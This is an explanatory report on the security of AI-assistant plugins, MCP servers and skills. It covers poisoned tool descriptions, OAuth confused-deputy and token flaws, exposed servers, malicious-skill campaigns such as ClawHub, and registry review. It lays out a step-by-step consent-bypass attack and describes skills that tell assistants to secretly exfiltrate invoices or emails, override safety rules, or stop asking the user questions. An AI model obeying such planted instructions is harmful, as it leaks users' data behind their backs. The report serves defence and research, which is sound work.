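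This kind of leak doesn't require an attacker. Acharya and Gupta use the term "context bleed" for information from one server that stays in the conversation and ends up in a request to another. If the office manager had asked about salaries and then asked for a message to the builder, the model might have included a salary figure that the builder had no reason to see.

In Microsoft's example from June 2026, a finance team's assistant can read the company's supplier records and send bank details to an outside server that checks them. The server's maintainer poisons its description, changing it to request a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices, supposedly for fraud detection. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the assistant collects the invoices, sends the summary to the server with its usual request and gives the analyst a normal answer. Microsoft says it has seen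 the technique used against business assistants in 2026, but it doesn't identify an affected organisation.

In this example, the supplier database would receive a permitted query, and the analyst would see only the answer. The checking server receives the invoices, but the attacker maintains it. The assistant handles both the query and the outgoing request, so its maker is best placed to compare them. The model also has both in its input and may detect that a question about one supplier doesn't require 30 invoices.

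Microsoft recommends software that inspects tool calls for sensitive data, and monitoring for unfamiliar addresses or unusually large requests. It sells products for both. Monitoring for new addresses would miss the invoice theft because the company had already approved the checking server. Inspecting the contents could catch it, but only with a rule about which data may go where. The office manager might have a good reason to send the salary list to an outside accountant, using the same two tools in the same order.

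## How can an honest integration let strangers in?

A plugin with no hidden code and no instructions aimed at the model can still let strangers into its users' accounts. This usually happens because a server checks whether the user has approved access, but not who is now using that approval.

This mistake is easy to make with a remote MCP server because one sign-in can involve different owners for the assistant, the MCP server, the sign-in service and the service that holds the user's data, and each owner can assume that another does the checking. Many servers are intermediaries that carry out assistants' requests at another company's service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested the sign-in process of 119 servers and found that 81 were intermediaries.

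### How a stranger inherits someone else's consent

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An intermediary can become one because of how it handles sign-ins.

Suppose an intermediary connects assistants to a calendar provider. The provider requires each program that requests access, which OAuth calls a client, to register in advance. Users may connect dozens of different assistants, so the intermediary registers with the provider once, under its own name, and lets assistants register with it automatically. FastMCP, a code library for building MCP servers, includes a component for this. The provider then receives every request from the same client, the intermediary, whichever assistant is behind it.

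If the intermediary does nothing further, a stranger can get in as follows:

1. The user connects their own assistant. The intermediary sends the user's browser to the provider, which shows a consent screen naming the intermediary.
2. The user agrees. The provider stores a cookie in the browser so that the screen won't appear again.
3. Later, a stranger registers a program with the same intermediary and gives a return address that the stranger controls.
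4. The stranger sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for this program, and the user clicks it.
5. The intermediary sends the browser to the provider under its usual name. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The provider returns a one-time code to the intermediary, which issues a code of its own and sends it to the stranger's return address.
7. The stranger exchanges that code for an access token and can now use the calendar through the intermediary.

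The provider applied the user's earlier decision correctly. But the user made that decision while connecting their own assistant, and nobody asked them about the stranger's program.

The Model Context Protocol's security guide requires intermediaries to record consent separately for each client. Before step 5, the intermediary must check whether the user has approved this program. If not, it must show its own consent screen, naming the program, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* gives developers a similar instruction because any client can register itself. FastMCP's component asks for consent by default, but a developer can switch protections off.

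Large companies have made mistakes of this kind. According to AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, the security firm Obsidian Security found a way to bypass the consent step on the MCP server of Square, a payments company. The bypass could have exposed merchants' profiles. Obsidian also showed how an outsider could have taken over an account through the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, after the user clicked once.

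Consent for each client works only if the user can tell the clients apart on the approval screen. A program that registers itself chooses its own name, and the Model Context Protocol's blog warns that users could approve a malicious one believing it to be the real Claude Desktop. The return address is harder to fake, because the stranger has to be able to receive the code there, but 72 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't show it. The address also helps less with assistants on the user's own computer, because it then points to that computer, and a malicious program running there can use the same one.

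All 119 servers had at least one flaw in their sign-in process, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total. The most common, found in 114 servers, was accepting any return address from an anonymous client. This is partly because the researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration, which is meant to accept unknown clients. Accepting them becomes dangerous when the consent screen is missing or misleading. The researchers also had to exclude 316 servers that companies had put behind strict access controls, so the 119 they tested were probably less well protected than average.

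### A valid token for the wrong service

Suppose a company uses the same sign-in service for its lunch-ordering site and for an MCP server that manages calendars. An employee who signs in to order lunch gets an access token for the lunch site. If the calendar server checks only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, it will accept the lunch site's token too. Anyone who breaks into the lunch site can then collect these tokens and use them to open employees' calendars.

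The missing check is of the token's audience, the service the token was issued for. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules require an assistant to name the server when requesting a token, and the server to reject tokens issued for anything else. This works only if the sign-in service records the audience in a form the server can check. The rules also require assistants to send the server's name to sign-in services that don't support this.

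In a related shortcut called token passthrough, a server forwards the token it received from the assistant to another service, such as the calendar provider, without checking that the token was meant for the server. This saves the developer from arranging a second sign-in, but the server can't reliably tell its callers apart, and the provider's logs may attribute its requests to someone else. A thief with a stolen token could take data through the server, and investigators would have trouble tracing the requests.

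MCP's rules forbid this. With an intermediary, the assistant needs one token to call the server, and the server needs another to call the calendar provider. The second should stay on the server. If someone steals the first, they can use only the tools the server offers, subject to any checks it applies, and can't call the provider directly.

An audience check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token with the service that issued it. The damage then depends on how long the token works and what its scopes allow.

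### What a stolen token can reach

A scheduling plugin might need only its user's free and busy times. A narrow token would give access only to those times, so someone who stole it could learn that the user is busy at three o'clock on Tuesday. A broad token for the whole calendar would also let the thief see that the appointment is with a cancer specialist, along with the guest list and joining link for Thursday's board meeting.

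Developers have an understandable reason to request the broad token, since it prevents errors when the plugin gains a feature and avoids another consent screen for the user. Under MCP's rules, an assistant can start with few scopes and add more later. The server can reject a request and name the missing scope, and the assistant can then ask the user to approve it.

This process can still produce a broad token. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the assistant should, under the rules, request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but some servers list every scope they support. An assistant that needs an extra scope normally keeps the ones it has, and nothing in this process removes a scope once the assistant has finished with it, so its access tends to grow during a long task.

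### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary.

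From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The records included customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. The stolen tokens could therefore give the attacker access to systems that had never been connected to Drift.

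Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but this figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core software. The tokens were valid, and Salesforce had no simple way to tell the attacker from Drift. The attacker had also obtained refresh tokens, so short expiry times would have offered little protection. The language model behind the chat agent plays no part in Google's account of the attack. The customers had trusted Salesloft to store their tokens safely and had no direct control over how it did so.

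A narrower connection limited part of the damage. On 9 August, the attacker used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read messages in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google said the attacker could reach only accounts specifically linked to Drift, not others at the same company. A token that covered a company's whole email system would have exposed everyone's email.

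On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attacker's access there but couldn't recover the exported data. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. The attacker had deleted some traces of the searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate.

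### Servers that don't check who is calling

A stranger can get in without stealing a token if a server uses its own token for anyone who calls it. Suppose a team sets up an MCP server for Slack and starts it with a powerful access token. The server then reads and posts messages for every program that calls it. A stranger who can reach the server over a network can read the team's messages too, and Slack receives only normal requests with a valid token.

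*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It differs from the confused deputy attack on a sign-in because the user doesn't have to click anything. The server has kept one person's earlier authorisation as a permanent setting. The paper contrasts MCP with Android, where the operating system controls access to the camera or microphone for all apps. Each MCP server's developer has to write the equivalent checks, and many leave them out or apply them to only some tools.

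To measure the problem, the researchers collected 6,137 public server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They built a program that finds each tool, traces what happens when someone calls it, and looks for a check on the caller before any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. When they couldn't tell from the code alone, they ran the server on their own machines and called the tool.

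They classed 2,846 projects, or 46.4%, as insecure. Their breakdown shows three patterns, and some projects had more than one:

| Pattern | Projects |
|---|---|
| No check on the caller at all | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| Checks during use that are incomplete or rely on earlier results | 1,639 |

The breakdown covers only 5,400 of the 6,137 projects, so the rate among those is closer to 53%. Popular projects were no more secure, judging by their stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Of the 66 projects in the breakdown with more than 1,000 stars, only 23 counted as secure.

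These figures describe published code, most of it from little-used projects, and the researchers didn't test servers that other people were running. Many MCP servers are local programs that normally only an assistant on the same computer calls, so a missing check matters much less for them. The 46.4% is best read as the share of projects that would be unsafe if someone shared them between users or put them on a network without adding protection.

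In a smaller review, the same researchers looked at 87 widely used MCP-related projects, each with over 1,000 stars, and found that eight had flaws that could let an outsider run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of these flaws. One project had fixed its flaw in its latest release, and another fixed its own after working with the researchers.

The remedy is to tie each authorisation to the caller who obtained it. On the Slack server, each person would connect their own Slack account, and the server would use that account only for requests carrying that person's credential. A name isn't enough, because a stranger can supply the same one.

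### How many servers are open to the internet?

Researchers contacted live servers for two other studies, with different results. Zhou and colleagues started from two search engines that catalogue machines on the internet. These gave them 28,715 possible addresses, of which 7,973 turned out to be working MCP servers:

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
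| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

This sample represents only servers that the two search engines could find, not those on private networks. Most of the open servers that the researchers looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use and forgotten to add a login. Anyone who connected to it could search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

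*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a smaller but more intrusive test. Padilla, an independent researcher, scanned for servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included registries, code-sharing sites and internet search engines. The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla ran a full set of security tests on 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

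A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, although Padilla found that some of these keys were predictable or even empty. In the largest scan, 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credential. Padilla's method left out servers that rejected unknown callers, which are the ones most likely to have a proper login, so the share among all internet-facing servers is probably below 91.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' sample it was about 70%.

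Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 "tool instances" that offered to run commands without requiring a login. A tool instance is one tool on one server, so a server with five such tools counts five times, and the number of servers involved was probably much smaller than 687. Padilla describes critical servers as those that let people run commands without a login, and rated 17, 41 and 35 servers as critical in the last three scans. Padilla identified the tools mainly from their names and descriptions and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some of the servers may run commands inside a disposable sandbox, where a stranger could do less harm. On the others, a stranger would have much the same control as through a reverse shell, without first having to get harmful code installed.

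Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later, but only 9 of 41 critical servers, the riskiest ones, had gone.

An exposed server can also give a stranger access to machines behind it. One server in Padilla's study had a tool that fetched any web address the caller supplied. Padilla gave it an internal address where Amazon's cloud machines can obtain credentials, and inferred from a long delay that the server had tried to connect. This evidence is indirect, since Padilla didn't retrieve any credentials. The weakness is another version of the confused deputy, because the server can reach an internal address that a stranger can't. Its developer fixed the problem by limiting the tool to approved sites.

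Padilla blames the defaults more than individual carelessness. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on the same computer, where the operating system already separates users. Developers later put servers on the internet, often through hosting services that provide a public address within minutes and don't require a login. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that many developers build just enough of the sign-in process for assistants to connect, and leave out checks that make no visible difference when everything works.

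### What MCP's rules require

MCP's first specification, in November 2024, had no sign-in requirements for remote servers. The project added OAuth in March 2025 and audience checks that June. Its current approach combines strict rules with a large exception:

| Subject | What the rules say | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a sign-in at all | Optional | Strangers calling an open server |
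| Sending a token with every request | Required | Reliance on an earlier caller's sign-in |
| Checking that a token is for this server | Required | Tokens borrowed from another service |
| Forwarding the assistant's token elsewhere | Forbidden | Token passthrough |
| Matching the return address exactly | Required | Codes going to a stranger |
| Requesting only the necessary scopes | Recommended | Excess access after a theft |
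| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended | Long use of a stolen token |

The strict rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorisation. Even then, the Model Context Protocol only recommends that servers reached over the web follow its version of OAuth. A developer can therefore follow the authorisation rules and still publish a server that lets anyone run commands. An open server is reasonable for some uses, such as searching public documentation, and requiring a login for every server would make those uses harder to offer. A rule based on what a server's tools can do would fit better, but the protocol provides no reliable way to check this.

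Requirements also have limited effect if nobody enforces them. For example, the rules require assistants to use a safeguard called PKCE. The assistant creates a one-time secret at the start of a sign-in and must prove at the end that it holds the secret, so an intercepted sign-in code is useless by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of their 119 servers accepted sign-ins without PKCE or with a weak form of it. An honest assistant would still use PKCE, but an attacker who prepared the sign-in link could leave it out.

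### What the July 2026 revision changed

The current version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were by then downloading MCP's code libraries more than 400 million times a month. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes six changes to authorisation. They apply established OAuth practice to a setting where one assistant may deal with many unrelated servers, and Tabata stresses that none of them is a new idea.

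The most important one addresses mix-up attacks. Suppose an assistant connects to two servers, one of them malicious. When the user signs in to the malicious server, its sign-in service redirects the browser to the honest server's sign-in page. The user signs in there, and the honest service returns a code. The assistant still treats the reply as coming from the malicious service, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can try to use it.

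Under the new rules, a sign-in service should include its own identity in the reply. If it does, the assistant must reject the reply when that identity doesn't match the service it started with. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that services don't yet have to include the identity, but that a later version is expected to make assistants reject replies without it. Until then, the protection depends on the honest service including its identity. Assistants must also keep the credentials they receive from each sign-in service separate and never use them with another.

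The revision also starts to phase out the automatic registration that caused many of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends a replacement in which an assistant identifies itself with a web address that its maker controls. The sign-in service reads the assistant's name and permitted return addresses from that page. A stranger could still copy a well-known name, but would have to publish it at a different web address, which the service and the user can check. The old method remains available for services that don't support the new one, and the project's policy is to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature.

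Another change affects servers that check a caller once and then rely on the result. Earlier versions of the protocol had sessions, which let a server recognise a series of requests as one conversation. The new version removes sessions, so each request has to carry the information needed to handle it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project presents this mainly as a way to make large servers easier to run, but it may also discourage developers from treating a session number as proof of identity. It doesn't fix caller identity confusion, because a server can still keep one powerful Slack token and use it for every request.

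Model Context Protocol's revised rules, *Authorization* (2026), still leave signing in optional. Padilla's last scan was four days before their release, and the other two studies are older, so none of them can show whether the revision has made servers safer.

### Keeping a server off the public internet

Many servers on the internet don't need to be publicly reachable. For example, a company may want ChatGPT or Claude to use an internal database without letting anyone else contact the server that connects to it. Two common methods can help restrict access.

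With a tunnel, a small program inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection to a relay, and the assistant's requests travel back along it. The server needs no public address, so scans like Padilla's wouldn't find it. A reverse shell gets past a firewall in the same way, but here the company has chosen who operates the other end and can restrict the connection to tool calls. However, developers also use tunnels to give a server on their own laptop a temporary public address, and anyone who learns that address may be able to call the server unless it requires a login.

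The second method is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check a website's certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller must also present a certificate, and the server refuses the connection if it doesn't accept that certificate. The server can keep its public address, but a stranger without an approved certificate can't even list its tools.

Both methods identify the connecting system, not necessarily the person using it. If an assistant's maker presents the same certificate for all its customers, the server still has to check each user's token to tell customers apart. Neither method prevents the confused deputy attack on a sign-in when the stranger's program connects through an approved assistant or relay, so an intermediary still has to record consent for each client.

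## How common are harmful plugins?

Researchers who have searched registries for harmful skills report that anywhere from about one in 600 to about one in eight listed skills are harmful. Most of the difference comes from a single campaign that filled a small registry with fake skills within a few days. Much less is known about how many people installed the harmful skills, or what they lost.

### A search through 98,380 skills

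In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected the skills on two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both build their lists automatically from public projects on GitHub. The researchers then narrowed the collection in three steps:

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Suspicious patterns in the files | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Suspicious behaviour when run | 762 | 0.8% |
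| Confirmed as malicious by reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

The researchers first used static analysis, which means inspecting a program's files without running it. Their software looked for 14 patterns, such as code that downloads and runs a script from elsewhere. They also had a language model read the written instructions, because a fixed search can't catch every way of phrasing a harmful instruction.

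Harmless skills can contain the same patterns, so the researchers then ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in a container, an isolated environment that holds only what they put in it. Monitoring software recorded each skill's network connections, the files it opened and its requests to the operating system.

The containers also held decoy credentials, which were realistic-looking keys that gave access to nothing. A skill has no legitimate reason to send such a key to an address that its description doesn't mention. When a decoy left the container, the researchers had observed a theft, which is much stronger evidence than finding code that could cause one.

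Two researchers then separately reviewed the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously, comparing each skill's behaviour with its description. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they didn't confirm were legitimate programs, such as password managers and tools for testing a system's defences.

The paper reports a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost every skill its method labels malicious is malicious. But the test used 150 malicious skills from the researchers' own confirmed list and 150 harmless ones that the first step hadn't flagged, so it left out the hard cases, honest skills that look suspicious. The paper also reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per batch of 60 skills. If half of each batch was malicious, precision was at most about 98%. The manual review is a better reason to trust the count of 157 than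 either percentage.

### Why 0.16% is a minimum

The true share of malicious skills in the collection is probably higher than 0.16%, because the method could miss some. The researchers ran only about 150 of the 94,093 skills that the first step didn't flag, and those were for the precision test. The two reviewers disagreed about 12 skills in that group and replaced them with others. Their disagreement suggests that some unflagged skills weren't obviously harmless, though it doesn't show that the 12 were malicious.

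The method could also miss attacks in skills that it did run. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited for a certain date, or for signs that it was on a company's server, would have done nothing suspicious. To check for missed attacks, the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that they had flagged but not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be attacks they had missed and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't produced.

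If the 1.9% rate holds for all 4,130 skills with untriggered code, about 78 more skills are malicious and the overall share rises to 0.24%. Counting all 4,130 as malicious would raise the share to about 4%. That estimate is much too high, even though the paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware", because ordinary programs also contain a lot of code that runs only under certain conditions.

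The study covers only skills and leaves out MCP servers, private collections and the official collections that assistants' makers curate. Its data is also going out of date quickly. When the researchers looked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills, which would be about 1.2 million.

### Two kinds of attack and one prolific publisher

Liu and colleagues sort most of the 157 skills into two groups. They call 110 of them data thieves, which download and run code from an outside server, usually to collect passwords and access tokens. Another 16 are agent hijackers, which contain instructions for the assistant to override its safety rules or the user's wishes. Another eight do both, and the other 23 do neither.

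One hijacker was an email skill that told the assistant to blind-copy an outside address without asking or telling the user. The address appears in the assistant's own call, so a user who inspected the call could see it, unlike with postmark-mcp. Another skill, for Slack, barred the assistant from using its tool for asking the user questions.

The two groups need different detection methods because software that monitors running programs can catch a data thief, but a hijacker may consist entirely of written instructions. Some skills fit neither description. One was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that had the assistant run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outsider.

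A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, and all contained the same 26 lines of text. In those lines, the publisher assured users that the skill never transmitted their credentials, but the setup instructions were to download and run a program from the publisher's server.

With a template like this, an attacker can add another skill with almost no effort, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Without this publisher, there would be only 25 to 35 skills that steal data instead of 110, and malicious skills would make up 0.07% of the collection.

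### The campaign on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw's skills, accepted skills in early 2026 from anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Koi audited all 2,857 skills that ClawHub listed around the start of February and classed 341 of them, about 12%, as malicious (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It attributed 335 of those to one campaign.

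The campaign's skills had names that people might search for. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 that offered to summarise or download YouTube videos. Others imitated ClawHub's own software. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, adds that OpenClaw's repeated name changes confused users, which helped the attackers.

Each skill had a professional-looking description with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program as required. Windows users got a link to download it, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, the window where a computer accepts text commands. The program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

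This worked because many legitimate skills also include steps for setting up another program. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, describes users as trained to trust such steps. Neither the registry nor the assistant checked whether the helper program matched the description.

Trend Micro, a security firm, found that instructions in the skills' main files led assistants to present the fake requirement to their users. A password prompt then appeared. Someone who would ignore such a request on an unfamiliar website may well accept it from their own assistant. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported that some skills instead told the assistant to run the download command itself.

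The six malicious skills outside the campaign worked in other ways. Two offered a working search of a betting site but opened a reverse shell whenever someone used it. Three asked users to install a fake login tool, and one, a weather skill, sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address.

### Why the counts of ClawHub skills differ

Several other counts appeared within two weeks:

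| Who reported it | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | All malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills that attackers published from 31 January to 2 February |
| VPNCentral | 1,184 | Packages that researchers had traced to 12 accounts by 5 February |
| Koi, update of 16 February | 824 | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 |

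OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* counts 386 skills and also mentions 28 from a few days earlier. All of these skills used the same outside server. Unlike Koi's count, the 386 aren't limited to ClawHub and include skills on GitHub, according to BeyondMachines' *ClawdBot AI Ecosystem Hit by Massive Supply Chain Attack Distributing NovaStealer*. Koi's audit also seems to have ended before the last uploads.

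On 4 February, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) repeated an early press figure that was lower than the one Koi had already published.

The count of 1,184 is larger than Koi's later count of 824, so timing can't explain the difference. The larger count may include packages that ClawHub had already removed. One account had published 677 of the 1,184, so the total depends heavily on whether a researcher links that account to the campaign. The counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

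Koi's count of harmful plugins more than doubled in about two weeks, but the registry grew faster, so their share fell from about 12% to under 8%.

### How 0.16% and 12% can both be right

Liu and colleagues' share is about 75 times smaller than Koi's. Removing the largest source of malicious skills from each study closes most of that gap:

| | Liu and colleagues | Koi |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 98,380 | 2,857 |
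| Malicious skills | 157 (0.16%) | 341 (11.9%) |
| From the largest publisher or campaign | 85 | 335 |
| Malicious among the rest | 72 of 98,295 (0.07%) | 6 of 2,522 (0.24%) |

Koi's share is then only about three times as large, although six skills are too few for a reliable comparison.

A campaign of a few hundred skills raises the percentage of malicious skills much more in a small registry than in a large one. If all 335 had also been in Liu and colleagues' collection, they would have raised the malicious share there only to about 0.5%. Those two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, also listed ordinary GitHub projects from thousands of developers, which lowered the percentage. Confirmed malicious skills made up 0.08% of the skills on skills.rest and 0.19% on skillsmp.com.

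Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, and attackers uploaded most of the harmful ClawHub skills between 31 January and 2 February. Trend Micro found that the campaign also reached SkillsMP, one of the two registries in the study, so the same search a few weeks later would probably have found more harmful skills.

The studies also defined "malicious" differently. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved suspiciously in a Linux container. A skill that asks a Mac or Windows user to install a "prerequisite" might do nothing suspicious there, because the container has no user to persuade. Koi counted these skills as malicious because of where the instructions led.

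Looser definitions produce much larger figures. An earlier study, which shares some authors with Liu and colleagues' paper, flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, a category that includes honest mistakes and ordinary functions. Readers could easily mistake that figure for the share of skills that are attacks.

These percentages don't measure a particular user's chance of installing something harmful, because people don't choose skills at random. Someone who searched ClawHub for a cryptocurrency tool in early February 2026 probably faced a risk far higher than 12%, while someone who used only a skill from a developer they already knew faced a much lower one.

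### The fake Claude Code skills of 2026

On 26 November 2026, the security firm AIR Security reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing altered copies of popular skills for programming assistants since July. Some had "improved" added to the name. The copies did largely the same work as the originals, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*.

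They also contained the real updater for Notepad++, a free text editor, under a different name. Like many Windows programs, the updater loads some of its code from a separate file in its folder, and the attacker had replaced that file with a harmful one. The updater's digital signature was valid but didn't cover that file. The harmful code installed malware that can download other programs, including one that steals passwords. Some copies did this during installation, and one did it each time the assistant used the skill.

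AIR counted 487 public repositories (project folders on GitHub) that contained the malware. Not all of them were fake skills:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies of fake skills | 413 |
| A fake version of the video game GTA VI, and copies made by bots | 51 |
| Projects of a real developer whose access token the attacker had stolen | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

The 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make of someone else's project, and they stayed online after the original account had gone. According to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026), 277 of them were copies of three fake skills. The figure therefore mostly measures how often people or bots copied a few projects.

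AIR's count can't give a percentage like those for ClawHub, because AIR started with known malware and looked for copies. But it shows that fake skills were still a problem ten months after the ClawHub campaign. At least one was still on the skills.sh registry in late November, with passing results from three security scanners.

### Why downloads are not victims

Infobae points out that the 487 are repositories, not infected computers or affected people. Download figures can be just as misleading, because they can include automated downloads and because attackers can inflate them to make an extension look popular. Koi's *When Both Marketplaces Fall* describes a set of malicious editor extensions with 2.7 million downloads on Microsoft's marketplace and over 200,000 on Open VSX. Koi judged that many of the installs were fake and that the real ones had exposed "thousands of developers".

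A real download may also do no harm. A ClawHub skill could usually steal something only if the user installed it, followed the setup steps on a Mac or Windows computer, and had no security software that stopped the malware. The TrojanPony malware works only on Windows, so a Mac user could have installed a fake skill without infecting the computer.

Counting listings can also understate the risk, since one popular plugin can reach more people than hundreds that nobody opens. The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 exposed up to 5,000 users through a single listing on Cursor's marketplace. People may not need to find a malicious plugin themselves, because an assistant can find one for them. In tests for Island's *AgentBaiting*, a report on another campaign of fake skills and MCP servers, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious projects when they searched for new capabilities,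 without being given a link.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Koi's ClawHub audit estimates the number of victims. The available estimates come from individual incidents, and most, such as Google's 700 organisations for the Drift theft and Koi's 300 for postmark-mcp, count those who may have been affected. Only one measures a loss, the $500,000 that a developer lost to the fake extension in Cursor. There are probably other losses that nobody has connected to a plugin. Trend Micro found that the version of Atomic Stealer it examined doesn't set itself up to keep running on the computer, so a victim whose cryptocurrency disappears a month later may find no malware and have no reason to suspect a skill that summarised YouTube videos.

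## Can review before publication catch a harmful plugin?

In early 2026, almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub. The registry now scans every skill before listing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic review submissions to their own directories. These checks can catch harm that is visible in what the developer submits. But developers who run a plugin on their own server usually submit a list of its tools and a way to test them, not its code.

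### What each check can reveal

| What the reviewer checks | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's identity | Someone using another company's name | A real person with bad intentions; a stolen account |
| The files | Known malware; hidden instructions; code that doesn't fit the description | Code that the plugin downloads later or runs on a server |
| The declared tools | Unnecessary inputs; text that tries to steer the model | What the server does with a call |
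| Behaviour in a test | Broken tools; results with data nobody asked for | Copies sent elsewhere; behaviour that starts later |
| The privacy policy | Data that the tools return but the policy doesn't mention | Whether the developer follows the policy |

Whether a review catches a harmful plugin can depend on which check the reviewer makes. The developer of postmark-mcp had a public profile with a real name and would probably have passed an identity check. The tool would also have passed a test, because the email arrived. Reading the code would have exposed the extra line that copied emails. But if the developer had offered the same tool as a remote server, that line would have stayed on the developer's machine, and a reviewer could have found the copies only by checking the email account's logs.

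### OpenAI's review

Developers who want a plugin in OpenAI's directory must first verify their identity, as an individual or a business. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out the remaining steps. The developer uploads the package, and OpenAI's software checks its listing details and any skills. If the plugin uses a remote MCP server, the developer proves control of the server's web domain, and the software scans the server's tools. The developer then gives the reviewers a test account with sample data, five requests that the plugin should handle, three that it shouldn't, and a video of it working.

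Because the developer writes these requests, they mainly test whether the plugin works. In OpenAI's example, a notes plugin has to find notes about a product launch and must not transfer $100 to another account. A plugin built to steal the notes could pass both tests. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company "may" perform automated scans or manual reviews, so approval doesn't prove that a person examined the plugin. OpenAI stores the tool definitions but no copy of the server's code.

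However, reviewers can see what a server returns. A common reason for rejection is that a tool returns personal data the privacy policy doesn't mention, sometimes in leftover debugging information. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires the policy to state what data the developer collects, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. Comparing the policy with the results is a good way to catch carelessness, but it can't establish what else the developer does with the data.

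The directory currently rejects any package that contains hooks, which are scripts that run whenever a certain event occurs. This keeps one of the riskier components out of the directory, but OpenAI tells developers who need hooks to have users install the plugin manually.

OpenAI doesn't vet custom MCP apps, which only an owner or administrator can add to a business workspace. Instead, while the app is in use, OpenAI screens prompts, blocks known malicious domains, checks actions that change data and asks the user to confirm them. Blocking known malicious domains offers little protection against an attacker who has just registered a new one.

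### What the tool labels mean

OpenAI requires developers to give each tool three true-or-false labels, which are annotations in the Model Context Protocol:

| Label | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool only retrieves data and changes nothing | Searching a calendar |
| Destructive | The tool can do something irreversible | Deleting an appointment |
| Open-world | The tool reaches the public internet or outside people | Emailing an invitation to a guest |

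A tool can have more than one of these properties. Emailing an invitation is also destructive under OpenAI's definition, because the user can't take the message back.

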